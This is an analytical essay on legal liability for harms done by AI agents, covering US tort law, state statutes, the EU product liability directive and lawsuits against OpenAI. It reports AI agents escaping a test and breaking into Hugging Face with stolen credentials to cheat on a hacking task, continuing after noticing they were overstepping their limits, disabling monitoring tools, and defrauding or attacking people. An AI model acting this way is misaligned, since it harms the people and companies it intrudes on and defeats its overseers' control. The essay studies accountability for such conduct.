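The argument that an agent's own act relieves its developer of liability is weak even under ordinary law. The agent isn't a legal person, so the injured party can't sue it instead. And an intervening act doesn't excuse a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against it. For example, a hotel that leaves a broken lock on a guest's door can't escape liability by blaming the burglar.

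In California, AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves other defences intact and expressly permits evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The developer can therefore still argue that no reasonable company would have expected what the agent did, or that the factory should have kept the agent away from the alarms.

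The developer would have a stronger argument if a hacker had tricked the agent into silencing the alarm. But Shapira and colleagues found agents obeying people who had no authority over them, so a developer should expect strangers to try to manipulate an agent.

State legislatures have also anticipated crimes by AI systems acting on their own. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Ramakrishnan quotes the law's definition of these risks, which includes a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. New York's RAISE Act is broader, covering autonomous conduct that would be a crime under the state's penal law.

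The difference could matter for an event like the factory fire. Silencing an alarm isn't on California's list, but a human mechanic who recklessly silenced one might be guilty of reckless endangerment in New York. However, both the fire and the attack on Hugging Face were far too small to count as catastrophes. SB 53 applies to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

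These statutes could still help plaintiffs. According to Lawfare, courts often treat the violation of a statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. Victims of a small accident would struggle to use SB 53 this way, because the legislature was concerned with much larger ones. They could more plausibly cite it as evidence of what developers knew, since a company that has had to write a plan for autonomous cyberattacks can't easily say it never thought of them.

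### Defects that science could not detect

In Europe, the neighbour must prove that the agent was defective, but not that the developer could have foreseen the defect. Under the development-risk defence, which some member states restrict, the developer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the developer knew. The relevant period lasts as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control, so a developer that runs an agent on its own servers must keep up with research published after the sale. A company whose model became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code might have qualified for the defence before Betley, Tan and colleagues published evidence of this effect, but probably not afterwards.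 A rival's secret test results may not count, because nobody else could have accessed them.

The defence also doesn't cover a danger that people know about but can't eliminate. In 1995, under an earlier version of the directive, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a girl injured by an exploding mineral water bottle. The bottler argued that no available technique could have found the hairline crack in that bottle. The court rejected the defence because everyone in the industry knew that reused bottles sometimes crack and explode. A developer that knows its agents sometimes disable monitoring tools is in much the same position as the bottler, even if it can't tell which agent will do it next.

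## Harm done by agents that were never sold

Products liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed commercially, so it doesn't cover the experimental model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. This gap may become more important because, according to Ramakrishnan, many people in the industry expect some of the most serious risks from AI to come from models that developers use internally.

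### Theft, testing and free downloads

A developer can lose control of a model without selling it. An employee might steal the weights from a poorly secured server, or a foreign government might intercept them on their way to a government laboratory. A developer might also lend the model to an outside tester without checking who works there. In each of these examples from Ramakrishnan, the thief could use the model to kill people, and the victims would have no products claim against the developer.

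In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards. The agent encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no product liability claim either, though he might have had one if a customer had bought the same agent and used it the same way.

Models that anyone can download for free are harder to classify. The third Restatement covers businesses that give products away to promote something else, so it may cover a developer that publishes a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. It almost certainly doesn't cover one that publishes them without a commercial motive.

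Courts could broaden what counts as distribution, as California's did in 1970 when they extended strict products liability to companies that lease out goods. But everyone in a product's chain of distribution is liable for its defects, so if publishing a model for free counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built a free app on the model could owe as much as the developer. Ramakrishnan would rather leave these cases to negligence.

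The European directive goes further by covering products that a company puts into service without first selling them, so it might reach an agent that a developer uses only in its own business. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company such as Hugging Face.

### What negligence covers

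The duty of reasonable care doesn't depend on a sale, so the brother in the sales agent example could sue the developer for negligence.

The closest precedent Ramakrishnan cites for stolen weights is *United States v. Stevens*. Robert Stevens died in 2001 after someone sent anthrax through the mail, and his widow blamed laboratories for failing to secure it. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory working with such material has a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. A developer would be in much the same position if someone stole a model that could help design a similar weapon.

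If OpenAI's agents had shut down a hospital's ventilators, the patients could have sued for negligence even though nobody had sold the model. The obstacle to a negligence claim by Hugging Face is the type of loss it suffered.

### Losses that are only money

Under the economic-loss rule, a careless defendant generally doesn't have to compensate people for financial losses unless it also injured them or damaged their property. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as some between professionals and their clients. After the factory fire, the burnt worker can claim lost wages and the neighbour can claim profits lost during repairs, but a café across the street can't claim for the month's trade it lost because the police closed the road.

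California's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to businesses near a gas leak in Los Angeles. The leak had driven thousands of residents from their homes, and the businesses lost their customers, but the gas hadn't damaged anything they owned.

The usual justification comes from *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants carelessly approved a company's books and a lender relied on them. Judge Cardozo rejected the lender's negligence claim, warning of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." The same concern applies to AI agents, since one that accidentally took down a cloud service for an afternoon could cost millions of businesses a little money each.

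The rule is a problem because it treats an agent's fraud like any other accident. Suppose an agent that is supposed to keep an online business profitable cheats a stranger out of their savings. A human swindler would be liable for deceit, an intentional tort that covers financial losses. The developer didn't intend any fraud, so the law treats it as a company that carelessly caused someone to lose money. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose escaped parrot says clever-sounding things about the market. People who buy shares on the parrot's advice can't sue the trader.

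Negligence law also gives little protection against emotional distress or wrongful detention when nobody suffers physical harm. If a shop's AI security agent locked an innocent customer inside, the customer would probably have no negligence claim against the agent's developer, even if the developer had been careless. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes".

### Intrusions that break nothing

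A former Intel engineer sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels, a tort that protects possessions other than land. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court ruled against Intel by four votes to three because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor interfered with their operation. The time Intel's staff spent reading and trying to block the emails didn't count as an injury to the computers.

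Hugging Face would have a better case than Intel did. Hamidi didn't break through any security, whereas OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines. But trespass to chattels is an intentional tort, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to touch those machines. Hugging Face could avoid the question of intent by suing for negligence, but then it would face the economic-loss rule.

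Computer crime statutes come closer to covering what happened. California's lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, which is presumably much of what Hugging Face spent. But it applies only to people who act knowingly. The federal statute also lets some victims sue, but it expressly bars claims for negligent software design.

### The computer-crime suit

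Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 under California's computer-crime statute. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes two allegations that address the statute's knowledge requirement. The first is that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems. The second is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "willful blindness" (deliberately avoiding the truth).

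Calling the agents' access "knowing" helps LASST only if a court attributes the agents' knowledge to OpenAI. The allegation of wilful blindness is more conventional. LASST points out that OpenAI disabled safeguards against hacking and gave the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. One of OpenAI's teams had also seen forbidden internet access in May, which helps LASST's case. But OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, which looks more like carelessness than wilful blindness.

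LASST brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break another law. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under it, and they can sue only if they have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, provided the spending served the group's existing mission and wasn't preparation for the lawsuit.

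LASST asks for an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without permission or causing others to do so. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not a party. Constantin also reports that, according to CNBC, this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. If so, nobody had publicly sued for damages in the 11 weeks after the attack.

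### The suit to stop development

On 12 November four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses under the same law. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is one of their lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists several incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face. In one, an agent got into an Australian government health database, and in another, an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

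The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence among the practices they call unlawful. No California statute forbids either, so this suit looks harder to win than LASST's, which relies on a recognised crime. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

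### California's public nuisance claim

California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance interferes with something a whole community has a right to, such as a clear road or a clean river. The state doesn't have to show that it lost money or that anyone sold a defective product. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors decades earlier, and required them to pay for dealing with the paint.

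The state's main difficulty will be showing that the danger is public. Hugging Face is a private company, and breaking into one company doesn't obviously interfere with a right that everyone shares. The California Attorney General therefore emphasises what might happen next, alleging that any computer connected to the internet is at risk. The other attacks in the complaint, on databases of widely used code and on foreign government health records, support that argument better than the Hugging Face attack.

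OpenAI can reply that it has already dealt with much of the danger. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company was adding more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The article also reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, which may make a judge less willing to trust its assurances.

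California and OpenAI also disagree about how open the company has been. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort", including publishing independent reports, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. The suit was less than three weeks old in early December.

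Other states have turned to statutes and court orders. A coalition of states argued that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Lotz reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court on 28 September to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

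### Penalties and court orders

None of these three suits would compensate Hugging Face, but any of them could change how OpenAI behaves. Damages depend on the size of the loss that courts will compensate. If courts treat Hugging Face's clean-up as purely economic loss, damages will be close to zero and give OpenAI almost no reason to be more careful. A civil penalty, which the defendant pays to the government, depends instead on the number of violations, so a developer can owe a large penalty after an attack that did little damage.

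California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The number of customers below is invented.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| An action in the attack on Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A customer whom OpenAI misled about safety | 1 million | $5 billion |

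The first figure is trivial for OpenAI, but the last would hurt it financially. Judges can award less than the maximum, but the total can still be high when a company misleads many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $1,250 per violation, about $302 million in total, against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

Penalties of this kind could mainly lead developers to promise less. If OpenAI owes far more for telling a million customers that its tests are secure than for letting its agents escape 80 times, the cheapest way to reduce its penalties is to remove that claim from its website. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. This may add little pressure, because the experimental model had no customers, unless the state can link the profits to misleading statements about safety.

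A developer facing only damages can decide that a risky test is worth the expected cost. If a court has issued an injunction against the test, a developer that runs it anyway risks sanctions for contempt, even if the test harms nobody. An injunction also partly avoids the judgment-proof problem, because it can stop a company from risking harm it could not pay for.

But a judge has to know what to order. The injunction LASST wants would forbid "knowingly" causing unauthorised access, and OpenAI would say this doesn't cover agents that escape against its wishes. An order requiring OpenAI to run its existing monitors on every hacking test, which it didn't do in July, would be easier to obey and enforce. Lotz quotes Whitmer as hoping that an injunction would "incentivize" the whole industry to change how it develops AI, though an order against one company wouldn't bind the others.

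The freeze that the non-profits want would put far more pressure on developers. Its effect on alignment would depend on whether it could be lifted. If a company could resume development once it proved that its agents stayed within their limits, it would have a very strong incentive to find a way to prove it. A permanent ban would remove the danger from new models, but also most of the commercial reason to align them.

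### Treating the agent as an employee

Under vicarious liability, employers have to pay for the torts that their employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employers did nothing wrong. Several scholars would extend this rule to AI, so that a developer would pay if its agent did something that would be a tort if a person had done it. The stranger whom an agent defrauded could then recover their savings, because the tort of deceit covers financial loss.

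The outcome in the Hugging Face case is less clear. An employer isn't liable for an employee's independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer's. OpenAI had told the agents to complete a hacking test, and they broke into another company to try to cheat on it. A court could treat the break-in as a forbidden way of doing the assigned job, or as conduct that served no purpose of OpenAI's. Vicarious liability is also a poor fit for models that someone has stolen or downloaded, because the developer no longer directs their work.

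Courts would also have to decide whether the agent had committed a tort. Ramakrishnan thinks this is manageable for intentional torts, because an agent that hires a hitman to achieve some goal has an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not the agent is conscious. Negligence is harder to judge, because courts ask what a reasonable person would have done and many agents do jobs that no person does.

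A court could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors. But if nearly all doctors come to rely on the model, the doctors will make its mistakes too, and the model will always look competent. If a general-purpose assistant runs someone's house and accidentally burns it down, the court has no obvious human to compare it with. The court could compare it with other AI agents instead, but Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose between agents with the same design, the same computing power or the same job.

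This objection is strong for honest mistakes but weaker for the behaviour that most worries alignment researchers. Humans also break into computers, deceive people and disable alarms, and courts have plenty of experience in judging such conduct. The maintenance agent is an easy case because a competent mechanic would not silence the temperature alarm on an overheating machine without checking the machine.

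Vicarious liability could also encourage the wrong precautions. Suppose a developer can either train its model to refuse suspicious requests for help with hacking, or check customers' identities before giving them a model that complies. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer would have some reason to choose the training even if the identity checks prevented more harm, because its liability would depend on how reasonably the model behaved. Despite this drawback, vicarious liability might do more for alignment than products liability or negligence, because those often reward restricting an agent more than training it better.

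### A duty not to release agents that commit crimes

Ramakrishnan's own proposal would base liability on the developer's carelessness. Courts would recognise a duty to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable person took them. If a developer carelessly failed to test its agent for fraud, the people the agent defrauded could recover their money. For intrusions, courts would borrow from the federal computer-crime statute. Ramakrishnan's example, which closely resembles what happened to Hugging Face, is a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database without damaging it, forcing the company to spend heavily on investigating and protecting itself.

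The duty is deliberately narrow, because a general duty to prevent other people's fraud might let victims sue a programming teacher whose student later defrauded them online. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer differs from the teacher because the developer made the agent, including whatever disposes the agent to commit fraud.

*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) provides some precedent. A charity lost money when an investment bank's employee defrauded it, and New York's highest court let it sue the bank for careless supervision. A dissenting judge objected that this was a textbook case of purely economic loss. The majority emphasised that the bank knew, or should have known from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud. A developer whose agents have cheated and deceived people in tests is in a similar position.

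Ramakrishnan also argues that because developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, they shouldn't now be able to deny responsibility for it. This argument is weaker because, as Ramakrishnan concedes, a victim could rarely show that they had relied on the promise. If promises created new liabilities, developers would also have a reason to stop making them.

This proposal fits Hugging Face's case best, if "releasing" an agent includes letting it escape. But Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and judges would have to adopt the new duty state by state. The award might also be small, and if the clean-up cost a few million dollars, OpenAI could easily pay that without changing its testing. The duty would have more effect on a developer that expected its agents to commit large frauds or break into thousands of companies.

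### The "reasonable agent"

Yao tries to define more precisely what care developers should take. Under the proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent would check its actions against the limits on its task, disclose its uncertainty, confirm important changes of plan with its user and keep a detailed log. A court could use the log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

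In one of Yao's cases, a volunteer software maintainer reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs and write blog posts, and hadn't read the post before it appeared. A rule that the agent must ask before publishing anything about a named person would probably have prevented the attack. If it hadn't, the agent's log would show whether the operator had approved the post.

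The standard works less well when the developer is also the user. A confirmation step does little in an automated test of hundreds of agents with nobody there to confirm. Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a "frolic", a personal errand for which the employer isn't liable. Yao also relies on strict products liability. When a factory has bought the agent, this approach could shift responsibility from the factory to the developer. OpenAI didn't sell its agents, so it might use the comparison to avoid liability as their employer while also escaping products liability. California's section 1714.46 should stop OpenAI from simply blaming the agents, but other states may not have such a rule.

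With a list of required features, developers would at least know what to do, which has often been unclear from product liability decisions. Logs and confirmation steps are fairly easy to build, and a jury can see whether a developer included them. Getting an agent to respect its limits is much harder, since an agent can notice that it is probably overstepping them and carry on, as one of OpenAI's did. A developer would have to solve much of the alignment problem to meet this part of the standard reliably.

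## Proving fault and cause when the model is opaque

Whatever duty a court recognises, the victim has to prove that the developer breached it and that the breach caused the injury. The neighbour can probably show that the agent silenced the alarm and that the fire followed. To succeed in negligence, the neighbour must also show that something the developer did carelessly led to the fire.

### Would the missing test have prevented the fire?

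Suppose the developer never tested its agent on alarms that keep stopping a production line, and a jury finds that a careful developer would have. The developer can reply that the test would have made no difference. The neighbour then has to show that the test would probably have revealed the behaviour and led the developer to make a change that would have prevented this fire.

The neighbour can lose even if each of those steps is likely. In an invented example, the agent silences a nuisance alarm in 4% of simulated jobs, so the probability that a test of 50 jobs would have caught it at least once is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. There is a 70% chance that the developer would have acted on the result. If the developer would have blocked the agent's access to the alarms, which prevents 95% of such fires, the chance that the test would have prevented this one is 0.87 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 58%.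 If the developer would have changed the agent's reward instead, which prevents 70%, the chance is only about 43% and the neighbour loses.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil names the need to prove negligence as one of two main ways current law falls short. According to Ramakrishnan's account of a more recent version of the argument, Weil thinks opacity makes it especially hard to prove that a developer's negligence caused an injury, because nobody can trace the injury back through the model's inner workings to a test the developer didn't run. Weil sees this as another reason to prefer strict liability.

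Proving fault and cause is hard, but the model's opacity contributes less to the difficulty than Weil suggests. If the developer still has the model, an expert can now run the test the developer didn't run and count how often the agent silences alarms. The best evidence of whether the developer would have acted on the result is what it did when earlier tests went badly. Neither kind of evidence requires understanding the model's inner workings, but both require access to the developer's models and records.

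A claim about permissions, like one about a design defect, is easier to prove because it depends only on the 95%. Such a claim won't always work, since an agent that defrauds people by email may have used only the permissions it needed for its job.

### When courts relax the proof

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts often make causation easier to prove when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole category of deserving plaintiffs. One example is the presumption that people would have heeded a warning.

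*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) is closer to the case of the skipped test. A naval hospital told a patient to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her husband had to show that the overdose, not just the drug, had caused it. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that an overdose is careless because it makes such harm more likely, so when the harm follows, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it. By the same reasoning, skipping the alarm test is careless because it makes the developer more likely to sell an agent that silences alarms. If the agent then silences one, the neighbour has enough evidence of cause to reach a jury, although the developer can still argue that the test would have changed nothing. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that Calabresi's version of the rule may be unusually generous to plaintiffs.

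The other famous examples help less. DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women, caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later. The daughters often couldn't find out which company had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. Courts also greatly relaxed the proof of causation for people with asbestos-related cancers, who might have handled many companies' products.

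In those cases the main uncertainty was whose product did the damage, whereas the neighbour knows whose agent it was. The DES rule would be more relevant to a cyberattack using an unidentified model that anyone could download. Even there it would fit badly, because the DES manufacturers all sold the same drug, while AI models differ greatly in what they can do.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan cites only in passing, may be the most useful precedent for AI agents. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. California's Supreme Court required the motel to prove that its violations hadn't caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that carelessly fails to record its agent's actions deprives the victim of evidence in much the same way.

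Ramakrishnan adds that judges tend to be lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, and that juries usually decide both questions in a single verdict. This is probably right, but it means a plaintiff who can't prove carelessness won't benefit from that leniency on causation.

### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Some scholars worry that disputes over carelessness will turn into expensive arguments about obscure engineering. Ramakrishnan thinks the worry is overblown. Courts can judge a careless driver without understanding how the driver's brain works, and they judge a carmaker by its policies, its decisions to release a new car and how many people die in its cars. They can judge AI developers in the same way.

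Plaintiffs still need an expert to explain the developer's records to the jury, and Ramakrishnan expects them to have trouble finding one. Many independent experts used to work at the leading labs, and some probably still own shares in them. Testing organisations such as METR also depend on the labs to voluntarily give them access to models, so they could lose their main work if they testified against a lab.

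Sometimes the accident itself is enough evidence of negligence. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who couldn't say what the workers had done wrong. He won because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

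One version of the doctrine requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which would be a problem for the neighbour because the factory was running the agent. The third Restatement requires only that such accidents ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was careless. Many states have a similar rule for products, under which a clear malfunction can be evidence of a defect even if nobody identifies the flaw.

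### A malfunction rule for agents

Ramakrishnan proposes adding a version of that products rule to negligence law. For the factory fire it would work as follows:

1. The neighbour proves what the agent did and that it led to the fire.
2. The neighbour shows that the behaviour was a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests two possible triggers. One is conduct that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. The other is conduct that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties.
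3. The judge lets the case go to the jury, even if the neighbour has no expert and no other evidence of carelessness. The jury may infer that the developer was careless, but it doesn't have to.
4. The developer can answer with evidence of its tests, monitoring and safeguards. It can also offer another explanation, such as a hacker or a change that the factory made.

The safety-expectation trigger suits the fire better, because silencing an alarm isn't always a crime. It also covers the expectations of third parties, so the neighbour doesn't need to have bought the agent.

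In a stronger version, the judge also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the jury must find the developer careless unless the developer proves that it probably wasn't. The two versions give different results when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. Since the developer holds most of the records, the stronger version gives it a good reason to preserve them.

How strongly a malfunction indicates carelessness depends on how common carelessness is and how much precautions reduce malfunctions. Suppose an agent from a careless developer is five times as likely to start a fire as one from a careful developer. If half of all agents come from careless developers, their agents start five out of every six fires. If only a tenth do, they start five out of every 14, and a jury that infers carelessness from the fire alone will usually be wrong. When nobody knows how to prevent a behaviour, careful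 and careless developers have similar accident rates, so the malfunction is very weak evidence of carelessness, and a jury that blames the developer anyway is in effect imposing strict liability.

This is a reason to let developers rebut the inference, and perhaps to prefer the weaker version as the industry's practices improve. It isn't a strong reason to reject the rule today, because many precautions that would prevent accidents are cheap and well understood.

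Another objection is that plaintiffs who don't have to prove carelessness will stop investigating it, so the public will learn less about how labs make decisions. Ramakrishnan answers that evidence of bad conduct also increases awards, so plaintiffs will keep looking. The complaint in *Raine* supports this, since it alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Ramakrishnan also thinks it unfair to make a victim with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit.

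### What the agent leaves behind

An agent can leave a much fuller record than a careless mechanic. The victim usually holds none of it.

| Evidence | What it can help to prove | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the agent's actions | That the agent silenced the alarm, and when | Developer or factory, depending on where the agent runs |
| Permissions and approvals | Who gave the agent access to the alarms | Factory, and often the developer |
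| The agent's written reasoning | What the agent was apparently trying to do | Developer |
| Evaluation results | What the developer knew before the sale | Developer |
| Emails and minutes about the release | Whether a bad result would have changed anything | Developer |
| Temperature readings | Whether a working alarm would have given enough time to act | Factory |

Yao would make the log the main evidence, partly because a court can read it without interpreting the model. The log works well for deciding whether the factory authorised what the agent did, but it provides little evidence about whether the developer trained the agent carelessly, because the training happened long before the log begins.

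Logs can also mislead. Working only from its own logs, Hugging Face probably misjudged what OpenAI's agents were trying to do. An agent's own reports can be false too, so the most trustworthy log is one that a separate system keeps and the agent can't alter.

American plaintiffs can get much of this evidence through discovery, in which each side demands relevant documents from the other. A company that destroys records when it expects a lawsuit risks penalties from the judge. But it usually has no general duty to create those records, and a developer worried about lawsuits may log less. *Haft* gives judges one way to discourage this.

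### How the European directive eases proof

Under the European Union's new *Directive 2024/2853* (EUR-Lex, 2024), which treats software as a product, the burnt worker would have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. Whether the developer ran a particular test would matter only as evidence.

Once the worker has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could help when the raw material is several million lines of logs. The court must then make certain presumptions in the worker's favour.

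| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The developer fails to disclose the relevant evidence |
| A defect | The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage |
| A causal link | The agent is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the worker shows that the point is likely |

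The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The one about obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's stronger rule, except that the developer must disprove a defect, and proving that it was careful isn't enough.

The last presumption deals most directly with opacity. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's text gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. Victims don't have to explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. They only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, whereas national law often demands a high degree of probability.

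Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker or implantable defibrillator from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. That rule could help an injured worker whose factory kept no logs of its maintenance agent, if records from other factories showed that the same agent often silenced alarms. But the court relied partly on how vulnerable heart patients are, so it might not extend the rule to maintenance software.

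The directive covers only certain losses. The worker can claim for burns and medically recognised psychological harm. The neighbour can claim if the damaged building is a home, but not if it is used exclusively for business. Purely financial losses that an agent causes aren't covered either, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out in an article about JPMorgan leaving customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

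The EU has also dropped the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with negligence claims by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Weil thinks victims will struggle to prove this link. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with agents, including some during testing. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European lawmakers were divided in October over bringing liability rules back.

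### When and where the directive applies

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the original rule, under which the directive applied to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction changed the date to 8 December, so the directive also covers products marketed on the 9th. If the factory's agent reached the market in November 2026, the old rules apply even if the fire happens in 2028, unless a later update changes the agent so much that it counts as a new product.

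Each of the 27 member states has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. By August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and another twelve had drafts, according to Reed Smith. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that week that the law had passed. The German rules take effect on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

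These delays matter because a victim generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the country has adopted it. The national laws will also differ somewhat. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues note in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from information it already has, whereas Finland's limits orders to how the company presents existing evidence. Neither would make a developer run a test it skipped. Finland and Sweden may make it easier to show that proof is excessively difficult, though Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

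### Developer, deployer and user

Even if the neighbour proves the case, the developer may not have to pay for the whole loss. Suppose the fire did $2 million of damage, and an American jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the factory. In some states each pays only its own share, so the developer owes $1.2 million, and if the factory is bankrupt the neighbour never gets the rest. In others the two are jointly and severally liable, so the neighbour can collect the full $2 million from the developer, which can try to recover $800,000 from the factory.

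Yao proposes dividing responsibility by who directed the work. When a person uses AI as a tool and controls each step, ordinary product rules apply. When the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, courts can borrow the rules for independent contractors, which depend on who controlled how the work was done. When the person follows the AI's advice, the closest comparison is professional malpractice. In Yao's example, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and they remained responsible because checking sources was their job. When the agent does something the user could not reasonably be said to have approved, responsibility moves towards the developer.

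A single incident can involve several of these stages. The factory chose the goal of keeping machines running, and the agent chose to silence the alarm. But the factory had given the agent access to the alarms, so it isn't clear whether silencing one was part of the job. Yao concedes that a user's instructions can often support either reading. Unlike an open permission, a log of the agent requesting and receiving approval would settle the question.

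The EUR-Lex text makes the developer's position harder in Europe. The developer owes the victim the full amount even when someone else's conduct, such as the factory's, contributed to the damage, although a court can reduce the award if the victim was at fault. Contracts can't limit what the developer owes the victim.

Many agents have more than one maker. Suppose a small company builds the maintenance agent on a large developer's model and sells it under its own name. The small company is liable as the manufacturer. The model's developer is also liable if the model was a defective component, but it can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the small company's design or instructions. The developer would presumably argue that the small company gave the model access to the alarms. A company that substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then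 puts it on the market also counts as its manufacturer. If the original manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe.

This protects victims well, but it doesn't ensure that the company best able to improve the agent's training ends up paying. The directive leaves that to national law and to contracts between the companies. It also lets a business customer waive any right to reclaim the damages from a small software maker, so the cost of a bad component can stay with a company that didn't make it.

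### What weak proof costs

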